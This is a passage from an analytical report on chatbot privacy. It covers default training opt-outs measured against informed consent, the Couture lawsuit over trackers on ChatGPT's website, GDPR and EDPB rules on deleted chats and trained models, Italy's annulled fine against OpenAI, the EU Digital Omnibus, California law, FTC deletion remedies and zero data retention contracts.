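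In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none opened the settings to opt out of training. In the second, a panel appeared whenever a message contained certain details. It offered to remove or replace them and displayed the training and memory settings. Eight students looked at those settings, and five used at least one.

The students usually kept a detail if they thought the chatbot needed it. One kept names so that the summaries would be accurate, and another removed birth dates after deciding that they didn't matter to a question about a car lease. They also weighed the effort involved. These are sensible criteria, but the students applied them only when something interrupted the task. The group was tiny and the data was fake, so the students may be more careful with their own letters.

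*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports on interviews with 21 people who used general chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen never read privacy policies. Ten of the 21 withheld or disguised details, and one woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a fictional character. Eleven took no precautions, because they trusted the company, thought precautions were futile or were glad to help others.

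### Testing the default against informed consent

In medicine, informed consent requires a doctor to tell the patient what will happen, and the patient to understand it and choose freely. The agreement must cover a particular purpose, and the patient can withdraw. ChatGPT's training setting, which is on until the user turns it off, is a useful example to compare with this standard.

OpenAI discloses this on a help page that anyone who looks can find within minutes. Disclosure is the easiest requirement of consent to meet, because a company can meet it by publishing a page, even if nobody opens it.

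Showing that users understand is much harder. Most participants in the mental health study never read the policies, and half of DuckDuckGo's respondents were unsure about training. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) cites a British study in which adults struggled to work out what chatbots' privacy features did. A patient who signs a form without understanding it has not given informed consent, even if the form is accurate.

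OpenAI has a good case that users choose freely, because those who refuse to let it train on their chats keep their chat history and all the ordinary features. But the setting is on by default, so OpenAI treats someone who has never heard of it the same as someone who agrees. A doctor quoted in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) made a similar point about AI tools generally, saying that the settings exist but depend on the user's vigilance.

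The students in Nezhad and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how many people the default might misclassify. After the panel showed them the setting, four refused training and five left it on. One of the five first said, "I would opt out of this", but changed their mind after reading the description. OpenAI labels the switch "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing sound a little selfish. "Let OpenAI train on my chats" would describe the same choice without the nudge.

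The purpose is not very specific either. As Christakis pointed out, "improve" can cover several uses of a chat, and a user can't accept one and refuse another.

Opting out affects only future training, since it does not remove a chat from a finished model. Some users have also reported that their opt-outs did not last. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, describes a September 2026 discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. One person said they had turned training off "last week" and found it on again that morning. Another said it was on after they resubscribed and updated the app. Several others, many of them in the EU, said the setting had stayed off for months or years.

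An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes "a great deal of painstaking care to respect people's privacy", but did not explain the reports. In a separate argument that week, people debated why OpenAI has one opt-out in the app and another on its privacy website. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI said that either is enough and that the company respects both.

These reports are weak evidence. People whose switch had stayed off had little reason to post, nobody knows how many accounts changed, and some users may have misremembered or checked a different account. A fault that resets the setting during an update would also explain the reports better than a deliberate policy, since a company that wanted to ignore opt-outs could do so without moving a switch that users can see. But the cause matters less for consent than whether OpenAI trained on chats from before users noticed the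 change. OpenAI could settle whether the setting changed by showing users a dated history of it.

### People who never used the service

When the woman uploads her letter, she also uploads the name of the cardiologist who wrote it. If she mentions that her brother has the same condition and hasn't told his employer, the provider has his diagnosis too. Karnam and colleagues found that location was the most common kind of personal data in their material, and that information about family and friends was almost as common. Mireshghallah and colleagues found private emails and text messages that users had pasted word for word into WildChat conversations, and a letter of recommendation that gave a student's mark.

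Her brother can't meet any part of the consent test. No company has told him about the chat, so he can't understand it or refuse. He has no account where he could turn off training, and he can't delete a conversation he can't see. His privacy depends on his sister's settings and on whether she thinks of him before she types.

One student in Nezhad and colleagues' study protected her own contact details more carefully than other people's, and remarked that this was "not good". Another protected other people's details more carefully than his own, which he shared freely. The panel could warn both students about a name, but it couldn't determine whether the person named would mind it being shared.

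People have always discussed their relatives with friends and doctors without asking permission, and nobody could get advice about a difficult brother otherwise. But a chatbot provider, unlike a friend, can keep a searchable transcript and can pass millions of such conversations to a court or a buyer. A provider can reduce the problem without troubling the user, for example by removing names before training, as Microsoft said it did. Removing names would help the brother less if the chat describes him well enough to identify him.

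Many of the people described in chats are children. DuckDuckGo found that 43% of parents who use AI had told it something they had never told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child, compared with 25% of users without children at home. DuckDuckGo did not ask whether those secrets were about the children, but some must have been. A father who asks about his six-year-old's tantrums creates a record without the child's involvement, and the child may not learn of it until adulthood.

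A 13-year-old who uses a chatbot can press "Accept" but is unlikely to understand how a stored confession might affect them at 25. Parents can decide whether the child opens an account, but they can't foresee what the child will type. If the child gives a false birth date, the company applies its default settings for adults, and the parents may never learn that there was a choice.

### Reasons to accept the default

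Defenders of the default can point out that adults accept terms every day without reading them. Few people read a car-hire contract, yet nobody says they hired the car without consent. A ChatGPT user who objects to training can opt out in under a minute for free. Asking permission for each use could also make matters worse, because people who see too many pop-ups learn to click them away.

This is a reasonable argument, but unread contracts work tolerably well because their terms are usually about what customers expect. A car-hire firm that claimed the right, on page nine of its contract, to copy the contents of a customer's suitcase would not get much sympathy. A user's click to accept a chatbot's terms doesn't show whether a clause on training is more like the insurance clause, which customers expect, or the suitcase clause.

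Users also benefit when developers train models on their chats. Real conversations show developers where a model misunderstands people, and stored chats can help them build better fraud detectors. People who opt out still get the improved model, but if everyone opted out, the model might be worse. Some people in the mental health study took no precautions partly for this reason.

That is a good reason to use chats, but it doesn't show that users agreed. Many countries collect cancer patients' records in registries without asking each patient, because the research saves lives. They do this openly, under legal limits and outside supervision. A provider could defend training on chats in the same way, and companies in Europe do rely on legal grounds other than consent. But it should make that case openly instead of pointing to a setting that many users have never seen.

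The third defence is that people's actions count for more than their opinions. People tell pollsters they worry about privacy, then upload their test results to chatbots. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and one explanation is that people don't care about privacy as much as they claim. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2020), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that there is no paradox, because attitudes to privacy are general while a decision to share something concerns one piece of information in one situation. Someone can value privacy highly and still decide that a particular disclosure is worth the risk.

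By uploading the letter, the woman showed that she wanted to understand her diagnosis, but not that she would accept its use for training. Nobody asked her about training separately, and it is included unless she finds the setting to turn it off. Cost also influences these decisions. In the mental health study, limited money often outweighed people's doubts about privacy, and Zaman and Hoque note that chatbots serve as informal doctors in countries where medical care is scarce or expensive.

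Solove also argued that managing privacy one setting at a time is an endless task, so people who give up on it may be short of time rather than indifferent. This fits the ten students, who ignored the settings until they were one click away. But the argument from behaviour still has some force, since five of the nine who made a recorded choice left training on after seeing the switch. Some people don't mind, though many of them wouldn't opt in if training were off by default, because of the same inertia.

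### Privacy as an appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge a disclosure without treating it as a trade. Under her theory of contextual integrity, people share information in settings that have their own expectations, and privacy suffers when the information is passed on in a way that breaks them. Whether a transfer does so depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is sent. The heart clinic respects the expectations of medicine when it sends the letter to the woman's family doctor. It would break them if it sent the same letter to her employer, even if several other people already knew everything in it.

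The theory explains how someone can share a secret and still regard it as private. It also covers the brother, because its test is whether information about him flows appropriately, whoever typed it. Zaman and Hoque apply the theory to chatbot memory, which can bring up a symptom mentioned in one conversation during an unrelated one months later.

Privacy expectations are less clear for chatbots than for clinics, because nobody has settled what kind of setting a chatbot is. A person asking about chest pain may think of it as a search engine, a notebook or something close to a nurse. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 people, and more than 80% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered them more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. This suggests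 people expect something closer to a private conversation than to a public post, but it doesn't establish that they expect the secrecy of a clinic.

Another difficulty is that companies can change users' expectations by ignoring them for long enough. If every chatbot trains on conversations by default for ten years, users may come to expect it, and the practice would then seem to fit its context. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow of information must also serve the purposes of its setting. Patients need to speak frankly to get good care, so a practice that made them hold back would fail that test however familiar it became.

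### The trackers on ChatGPT's website

A lawsuit in California depends on whether accepting a policy counts as consent. On 13 May 2026 Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user from San Diego, sued OpenAI on behalf of everyone in the United States who had used its website. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* (2026) reported that Couture had asked ChatGPT about health and money. The complaint alleges that, as users typed, OpenAI passed information about their questions to Meta and Google.

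PPC Land (2026) describes how this allegedly worked. ChatGPT gives each conversation a short title, which also appears on the browser tab. The website contained the Meta Pixel, code that Meta supplies to other companies to measure and target advertising. The Pixel made the user's browser send the title to Meta, along with a cookie, a small file that identified the user's Facebook account. Google's analytics code sent Google the same title. When people logged in, it also sent a hash of their email address, which is a code computed from the address. Google can compute the same code for addresses it already knows and look for a match.

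The complaint includes a recording of this traffic from 28 April 2026. In it, a question about who won the 2005 Super Bowl became the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", which went to Meta with the Facebook identifier. That is fairly good evidence that titles left the site, but it doesn't show what Meta or Google received when someone asked about an illness. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals wondered whether OpenAI tells the model that writes the titles to leave out sensitive information.

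OpenAI did not publicly answer the allegations at first. In July it asked the judge, Marilyn Huff, to dismiss the case on the grounds that Couture had accepted its privacy policy when she created an account, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). Couture then rewrote the complaint to quote OpenAI's own marketing, including a January report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" for 40 million people a day. In August OpenAI asked again for dismissal, arguing that all her claims fail because "she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Those documents disclose that prompts may go to vendors and service providers, and Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that they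 make no exception for prompts about health or budgeting.

The defence is weak when judged by the parts of informed consent. "Vendors and service providers" is accurate but incomplete, and few readers would take it to mean that Facebook's owner could learn the subject of their chat. The stated purpose was also vague. PPC Land points out that OpenAI first disclosed that it shares user information with marketing partners for targeting in its US privacy policy of 30 April 2026, two days after the recording in the complaint. OpenAI could answer that the new passage concerns a different kind of sharing, and that the older wording already covered this one.

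A court might not require informed consent in the medical sense. Lawyers in such cases argue over whether a reasonable user would have known about the disclosure from the policy, and the results vary. *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Lia, 2026) describes another tracking case in which the argument from a privacy policy succeeded at an early stage. In June a different federal judge in California let a claim against the pharmacy company Express Scripts go ahead because the customer had adequately alleged that Meta collected health information without consent, Bloomberg Government reported. In 2025 a jury found that Meta broke California's wiretapping law by collecting health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app.

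The federal wiretap law may also give OpenAI a defence, because it normally lets a participant in a conversation disclose it. Couture argues that this exception does not apply when the purpose is to commit another wrong, such as an invasion of privacy. She is asking for up to $10,000 per violation under that law and at least $5,000 under California's. The class could have millions of members, so it could claim billions of dollars.

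Other suits make similar claims. One filed in March accuses the AI search company Perplexity of sending users' conversations to Meta and Google, and names all three as defendants. The plaintiff in another suit against OpenAI, *Lim v. OpenAI*, withdrew it on the day Couture filed hers, before any ruling, as the blogger p4sc4l (2026) noted in *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*.

The marketing quotations are relevant to what users expected. On Nissenbaum's account, it matters a great deal that OpenAI invited people to bring it their health questions, because a company that presents its product as an ally in healthcare encourages people to treat it like one. The invitation makes no difference if the policy is the whole agreement. OpenAI called users' chats private when it fought the publishers' demand for 20 million of them. It can consistently object to a court giving chats to strangers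 and still let its own contractors handle them, but that position is harder to explain if Meta was one of the recipients.

If the woman had been logged in to Facebook when she asked about her letter, and the complaint is right, Meta could have received a title such as "Understanding Blood Thinner Letter" with her account number. Deleting the chat from ChatGPT would not have deleted Meta's record.

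## What privacy law requires and what regulators have found

OpenAI's defence in the California case is that Couture accepted its privacy policy. That argument would do little to help the company in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to justify each use of a person's data, whether or not the person clicked "Accept". Each member state has a data protection authority that enforces the law. It can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

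A regulator can therefore require a provider to answer the most important questions, such as how long it keeps a deleted chat and who has read it. But most answers stay in the regulator's files, and the public sees only the decision, if there is one.

Some companies also refuse to answer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, but it did not get a proper account of how DeepSeek stored chats.

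### A deleted chat under European law

Suppose the woman with the heart-clinic letter lives in the EU. She left the training setting on, the provider trained a model on her chat, and she then deleted the chat. Four duties in the GDPR affect what happens to the copies.

The provider needs a legal ground for each use of the data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" to improve its models, and this ground has three conditions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on how to read the law, set them out in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the company must have a lawful interest that it has stated clearly and precisely. Second, it must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Third, the user's interests must not outweigh the company's, and this depends partly on what users could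 reasonably expect.

A chatbot provider could have trouble at each step of the legitimate interest test. "Improving our services" is not a very precise purpose, and training only on the chats of people who opt in would be less intrusive. Users' expectations are probably the provider's weakest point, since DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that many users don't know chats can be used for training. In the provider's favour, the EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, and an easy opt-out helps if it goes further than the right to object that the law already gives.

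A court in Cologne came closest to testing whether companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI on users' chats. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, it accepted that legal basis for adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and refused to stop Meta from training on them. But unlike people who post publicly, someone who uploads a clinic's letter to a chatbot doesn't expect strangers to read it.

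The letter is also a problem because it concerns her health. The GDPR bans the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. A provider that trains on millions of chats without removing the medical ones has a weak legal case, although it could argue that it isn't looking for medical information and can't reliably recognise it.

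The second duty is to keep data no longer than its purpose requires, though the law sets no number of days. Each copy has its own purpose, so the provider must be able to explain separately why it needs the copy in a user's chat history, the copy in the training set and any copy it holds for safety. The Irish authority could, for example, ask Google whether it needs to keep temporary chats for two months to detect abuse, and Google would have to give reasons that it has not given to reporters.

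The provider must also tell people who receives their data. When it collects the data, it may name only categories of recipients, such as "service providers". But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that a person who asks afterwards is normally entitled to the recipients' actual names. The woman could write to the provider and ask which contractors received her chat. American users have no such general right, and few Europeans seem to know they have it.

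People can ask a company to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. The company may keep data it needs to meet legal duties or handle legal claims, so a deleted chat may be preserved for a lawsuit. The extent of the right to erasure also depends on which copy of the data is involved.

| Copy | Must the provider erase it on request? | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chat in her account | Yes, unless a legal duty or claim requires it | Clear |
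| Training copy still linked to her | Yes, if she objects or withdraws consent and the provider has no overriding reason | Clear, but little tested on chatbots |
| Copy without her name | Yes, if the text still identifies her and she can help the provider find it | Unclear how hard the provider must look |
| Finished model | Only if the model contains personal data about her | Disputed between authorities |

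The third row matters for the chats that Google keeps after human reviewers have read them. Under the GDPR, a company that can show it cannot tell whose data it holds does not have to act on most requests, unless the person supplies details that identify the data. The woman could supply her name, the date and a sentence from the letter. Google would then have to explain why it could not search its reviewed chats for those details, which would be hard if her name is still in the text.

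### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so if a trained model is anonymous, people have no right under the GDPR to have anything erased from it. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. The Board answered in December that they do not.

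The EDPB reasoned that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the model contains no separate records, and that people can sometimes extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their personal data or that ordinary use would reveal it by accident. An authority has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, including those of skilled attackers.

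The Board's standard is demanding. Under its wording, a model that had memorised one person's often-repeated address would not be anonymous, even if it would never reveal most people's chats.

The company has to provide the evidence. Authorities should look at how it chose its sources, whether it removed or disguised personal details before training, and how well the model withstands attempts to extract them. They may ask for less evidence when only the company's employees can use the model than when anyone can download it. Failed attempts at extraction prove little, so even a careful company may find it hard to show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant.

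Five months earlier, by contrast, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had concluded that a language model stores no personal data, so merely storing one does not fall under the GDPR. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), the reason was that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals". People could still ask for a chatbot's inputs and outputs to be deleted or corrected, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* notes. Under Hamburg's view, the woman could have her chat erased and could object if the chatbot repeated her diagnosis to a stranger, but she could not ask the provider to change the model.

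Hamburg's data protection authority was right that no single weight in a model represents a particular person's letter. But it is hard to say that a model has no association with a person when it can fill in a missing detail of that person's biography, as in the *Hubble* experiment. *Hubble* appeared after Hamburg's paper, and its strongest results came from texts repeated many times in the training data, so Hamburg's description may still fit most individual chats.

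*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further than the Board and argues that developers should treat a model that memorises personal data as personal data itself. People's rights to access, correct and erase their data would then apply to the model, and nobody yet has a reliable and efficient way to honour them.

*Do LLMs actually store data?*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, compares the two positions. It points out that under the Board's view, a business that wants to use another company's model must first check whether the developer trained it lawfully, which takes considerable effort, while under Hamburg's view it doesn't have to.

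The Board's answer guides the authorities but does not bind courts, and it did not end the disagreement. Germany's federal data protection commissioner was still asking for comments on the subject in the summer of 2025, according to the BfDI's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies of the songs, while London's High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the pictures it was trained on.

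The Board also considered models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, authorities must decide case by case whether the company may keep using it, and another company that adopts it must check whether it was trained lawfully. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. Authorities can still punish the training itself, and in serious cases they can order a company to erase the dataset or the model.

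Under this last rule, a provider that trained on chats without a legal ground could pay a fine and keep the improved model, as long as nobody could extract the chats from it. That makes sense if the law is meant to protect people from exposure, but less sense to a user who never wanted the provider to use the chat at all.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Garante was the first European authority to act against ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop offering the service in Italy, and OpenAI restored it about a month later after making changes. The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

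*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists five alleged breaches by OpenAI: training its models without a legal basis, telling people too little in its privacy policy, having no system for checking users' ages, not notifying the Garante of the bug that exposed chat titles in March 2023, and not running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for the missing legal basis.

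OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The company said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy over the period concerned.

A court in Rome suspended the order in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The full reasoning followed in May, as PPC Land reported. Judge Damiana Colla considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong authority. The authority in the member state where a company has its main European office normally leads cases that affect several countries. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main European office on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the fine.

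The Garante replied that the breaches it had punished were over by then, and that it had sent Ireland the material on any that were continuing. The judge disagreed, ruling that jurisdiction depended on the date of the decision, and that Ireland had jurisdiction on that date. Other national authorities had already handed over their files.

The Garante, which could compel answers, reached its findings after more than a year of investigation. No court has found them wrong or upheld them, and the decision has no legal force. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante has taken the decision off its website. The findings are reasonable evidence of how OpenAI behaved in ChatGPT's first months, after a hurried launch, but poor evidence of how it behaves in 2026. None of the five alleged breaches concerned how long OpenAI kept people's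 chats.

That article counts one European fine over generative AI, which no longer stands. It leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, partly because Luka had no legal basis for processing users' data. Luka's case shows that the authorities can still fine a provider with no main office in the EU, since the rule that protected OpenAI applies only to companies that have one.

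The Irish authority now handles the questions about OpenAI, and it is also the lead regulator for Google and Meta. It has acted quickly at least once, going to court in August 2024 to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed not to use the posts it had collected since May. Having one lead authority spares companies a different ruling in every country, but it also means that almost everything Europeans learn from regulators about the large chatbots depends on that authority's priorities.

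### Passing on chats without names

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about data sharing by the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key linking the codes to the names. Several people complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the agency sued.

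The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) contains three findings that also matter for AI chats. Someone's personal opinion is always information about that person, because it expresses their thinking. Data with the names replaced can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the organisation collects it, and depends on what the collector knows.

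As Constantin pointed out, the third finding applies to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations for Project Lily. OpenAI knows whose account a chat comes from, so it has to tell European users that others may receive it, even if no contractor could work out who wrote it. That duty is clear, but it is less clear whether OpenAI met it by mentioning service providers in its policy and human reviewers on a help page. The GDPR requires the information to be easy to find and in plain language, and an authority would have to judge whether it was.

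The second finding could help companies. A contractor, or the buyer of a bankrupt chatbot firm's de-identified data, could argue that the chats aren't personal data in its hands and that it has no legal duties to the writers. The test is whether the recipient could reasonably identify the writers. AI agents have made that much easier, so the argument is weaker than it would have been five years ago. The memory summaries shown to Lily reviewers would not help a contractor's case.

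The Court sent the dispute back to a lower court, where both sides withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. The dispute therefore ended without a final judgment on the comments, but the Court's reading of the law stands.

### The proposal to change Europe's rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus, partly to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, must both approve the proposal. The Council's position has changed considerably.

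| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Personal only for a holder who can reasonably identify the person | Change deleted | Existing definition kept |
| Data with names replaced | Commission may set criteria | Power deleted | New rules, with guidance from the EDPB |
| AI training as a legitimate interest | Recognised in the law | Deleted | Recognised, with a right to object |
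| Sensitive data, such as health | Exception for leftover data in AI systems | Not among the main deletions | Training allowed with new safeguards |

The first column is based on a summary by the law firm Jones Day (2025), and the second on Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The definition in the first row met the most resistance. Under the Commission's version, a company could have treated a chat as outside the law because it could not itself identify the writer, even if the next recipient could. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers in February to reject the change, which the EDPS thought went beyond the Court's ruling. The governments rejected it, as White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

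The clause on AI training disappeared in May and came back in the position that the governments agreed on 21 October, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the clause would make using personal data "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically, even for things people typed into chats decades ago. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes a milder change, in which companies would still rely on the existing legitimate-interest ground and people could still object.

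The difference is whether a company would have to weigh its own interest against the user's before training. If that step stays, the clause mostly confirms what the EDPB already accepts. If it doesn't, a European user who had never heard of the setting would have little protection beyond the right to object, and objecting after training doesn't remove a chat from the model. noyb campaigns against the clause and describes it in the worst light, but its point about old data is fair. Companies would still be bound by their own promises about old chats, but many old chats aren't covered by one.

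noyb writes that Germany supported the change, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both can be true, because the German objections Rudl mentions concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions then have to negotiate a common text. Until then, the existing rules apply to every chat in the EU.

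### What California gives a chatbot user

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the strongest state law, and 19 other states had passed their own by the time King and colleagues wrote. They list six rights that the Californian act gives consumers: to know what a company has collected about them, delete it, correct it, limit the use of sensitive information, refuse the sale or sharing of their information, and receive equal treatment after using any of these rights.

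The list does not include a right to refuse training. Unlike in Europe, a company needs no legal ground to collect a chat, as long as it describes what it does. If the woman lived in Fresno, her best protection against training would be the right to limit the use of sensitive information, including health information. But that right doesn't apply when a company isn't using the information to infer things about her, and a provider could say that it trains on her letter to improve the model's English.

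A user could ask for deletion, and the provider would have to pass the request on to its contractors. But the law lets a company keep data for security, to meet legal duties, and for internal uses that fit what its customers would reasonably expect. As in Europe, it is an open question whether users expect their chats to be used for training. The law doesn't cover de-identified chats if the company meets certain conditions.

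European authorities disagree about whether an AI model can itself contain personal data, but California has legislated on the question. Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. Read literally, this means the right to deletion covers a model that has memorised a user's letter. What a provider would have to do about such a request is untested, though the legislature almost certainly did not intend providers to retrain a model for one request.

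Users can't enforce most of these rights in court. The act lets them sue over certain data breaches, but if a provider ignores a deletion request, users have to complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general. The large 2026 cases against providers have therefore relied on wiretapping and consumer law, and the attorneys general who opposed Character.AI's sale of chat histories objected in bankruptcy court.

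New California rules took effect in January 2026. One law requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, but it mainly covers the chatbot's behavior rather than how long its maker keeps conversations. Regulations under the state's privacy act are more useful for learning about storage, because they require companies that process sensitive information to assess the risks in writing, and the state's privacy agency can ask to see the assessments. The first summaries of these assessments are due in 2028.

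### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company deceives consumers or treats them unfairly. In February 2024, the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned that quietly changing the terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the FTC's objection to telling people about AI training only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to a policy. The agency cited its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading course, which had changed its privacy policy so that it could share data it already held.

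Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) reads the FTC's blog post as a rule that companies must give prominent notice or get consent before applying looser terms to data they already hold. That is good advice for the firm's clients, but the post doesn't bind courts, and the FTC wrote that such a change "may be" unlawful.

By that standard, Anthropic's and Google's changes to their storage periods look fairly safe, since both companies announced them and applied them mainly to new chats. OpenAI's use of old conversations to choose advertisements is a harder case because the FTC's warning covers looser uses of data as well as looser sharing. The outcome would probably depend on how clearly OpenAI told users about this use and whether they had a real chance to refuse.

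The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. Its main concern was children, but it also asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. Privacy researchers have been unable to get answers to a similar question. Such inquiries can take years. One into social media and video services began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. The FTC usually publishes general findings without each company's replies.

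The FTC's strongest remedy is to make a company delete what it built with people's data. King and colleagues counted three companies that had to delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it, and none was a large developer of language models. In 2021, for example, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and it had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The settlement required it to delete the photos and the face recognition models.

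A 2023 case against Amazon involved a product closer to a chatbot, the Alexa voice assistant. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had kept written transcripts after parents asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon paid $25 million and accepted a ban on using deleted voice data to improve its products. These two cases would be the obvious precedents if a chatbot provider trained on chats that it had told users it would erase.

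These cases were settlements, so no court had to decide whether the remedy was proportionate. Everalbum lost a feature of a small app. Deleting a chatbot model that hundreds of millions of people use, because its training data included some chats that should have been erased, would be far more drastic. The agency would more likely order the provider to delete the training set and leave the chats out of later models. It required Everalbum to provide a sworn statement that it had carried out the deletion, which is about as far as a regulator can go without inspecting the servers itself.

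## How anyone could check that data is not kept

The FTC required a sworn statement from Everalbum, and a false one could have brought penalties, but customers still had to take the company's word about its own servers. Evidence that an AI provider holds no copy of a message can come from a contract, an outside audit or a technical proof of which program the server runs. Users can also run the model on their own machine, which leaves no provider to check.

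| Ground for belief | Who can check | What they can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The business customer, and a court in a dispute | The wording and the functions it covers | That the servers follow the wording |
| Outside audit | The auditors, and customers who may read their report | Settings, records and a sample of systems | That the auditors saw every system, and that nothing changed afterwards |
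| Technical proof | The user's device, and researchers who study the published software | Which program the server runs | The chip, and everything outside its sealed part |
| Own machine | The user | Whether anything leaves the machine | The program that runs the model |

A technical proof that data is not kept would help people with free accounts most, because a phone can check it automatically. Unlike a bank, these users cannot negotiate a contract or ask for an auditor's report.

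### What a zero data retention contract covers

Suppose the heart clinic uses OpenAI's API to turn its letters into plain language, and OpenAI has approved the clinic for zero data retention. OpenAI should then store neither the letter nor the simpler version after sending the reply. The clinic can check in its account settings that the control is on, but it cannot look at OpenAI's logs. It can also check the setting for each project, since the control can be turned off for a single project.

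The contract also doesn't cover everything the API can do. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, these copies could remain as of November 2026:

| What the clinic uses | What OpenAI may still store |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text requests | An encrypted cache of intermediate results, for up to 24 hours |
| Spoken replies | Audio data, for an hour |
| Long jobs that run in the background | The reply, for about ten minutes |
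| Uploaded files, stored conversations or fine-tuning | The material, until the clinic deletes it |
| An image that a scan marks as possible child sexual abuse | The image, for a person to review |

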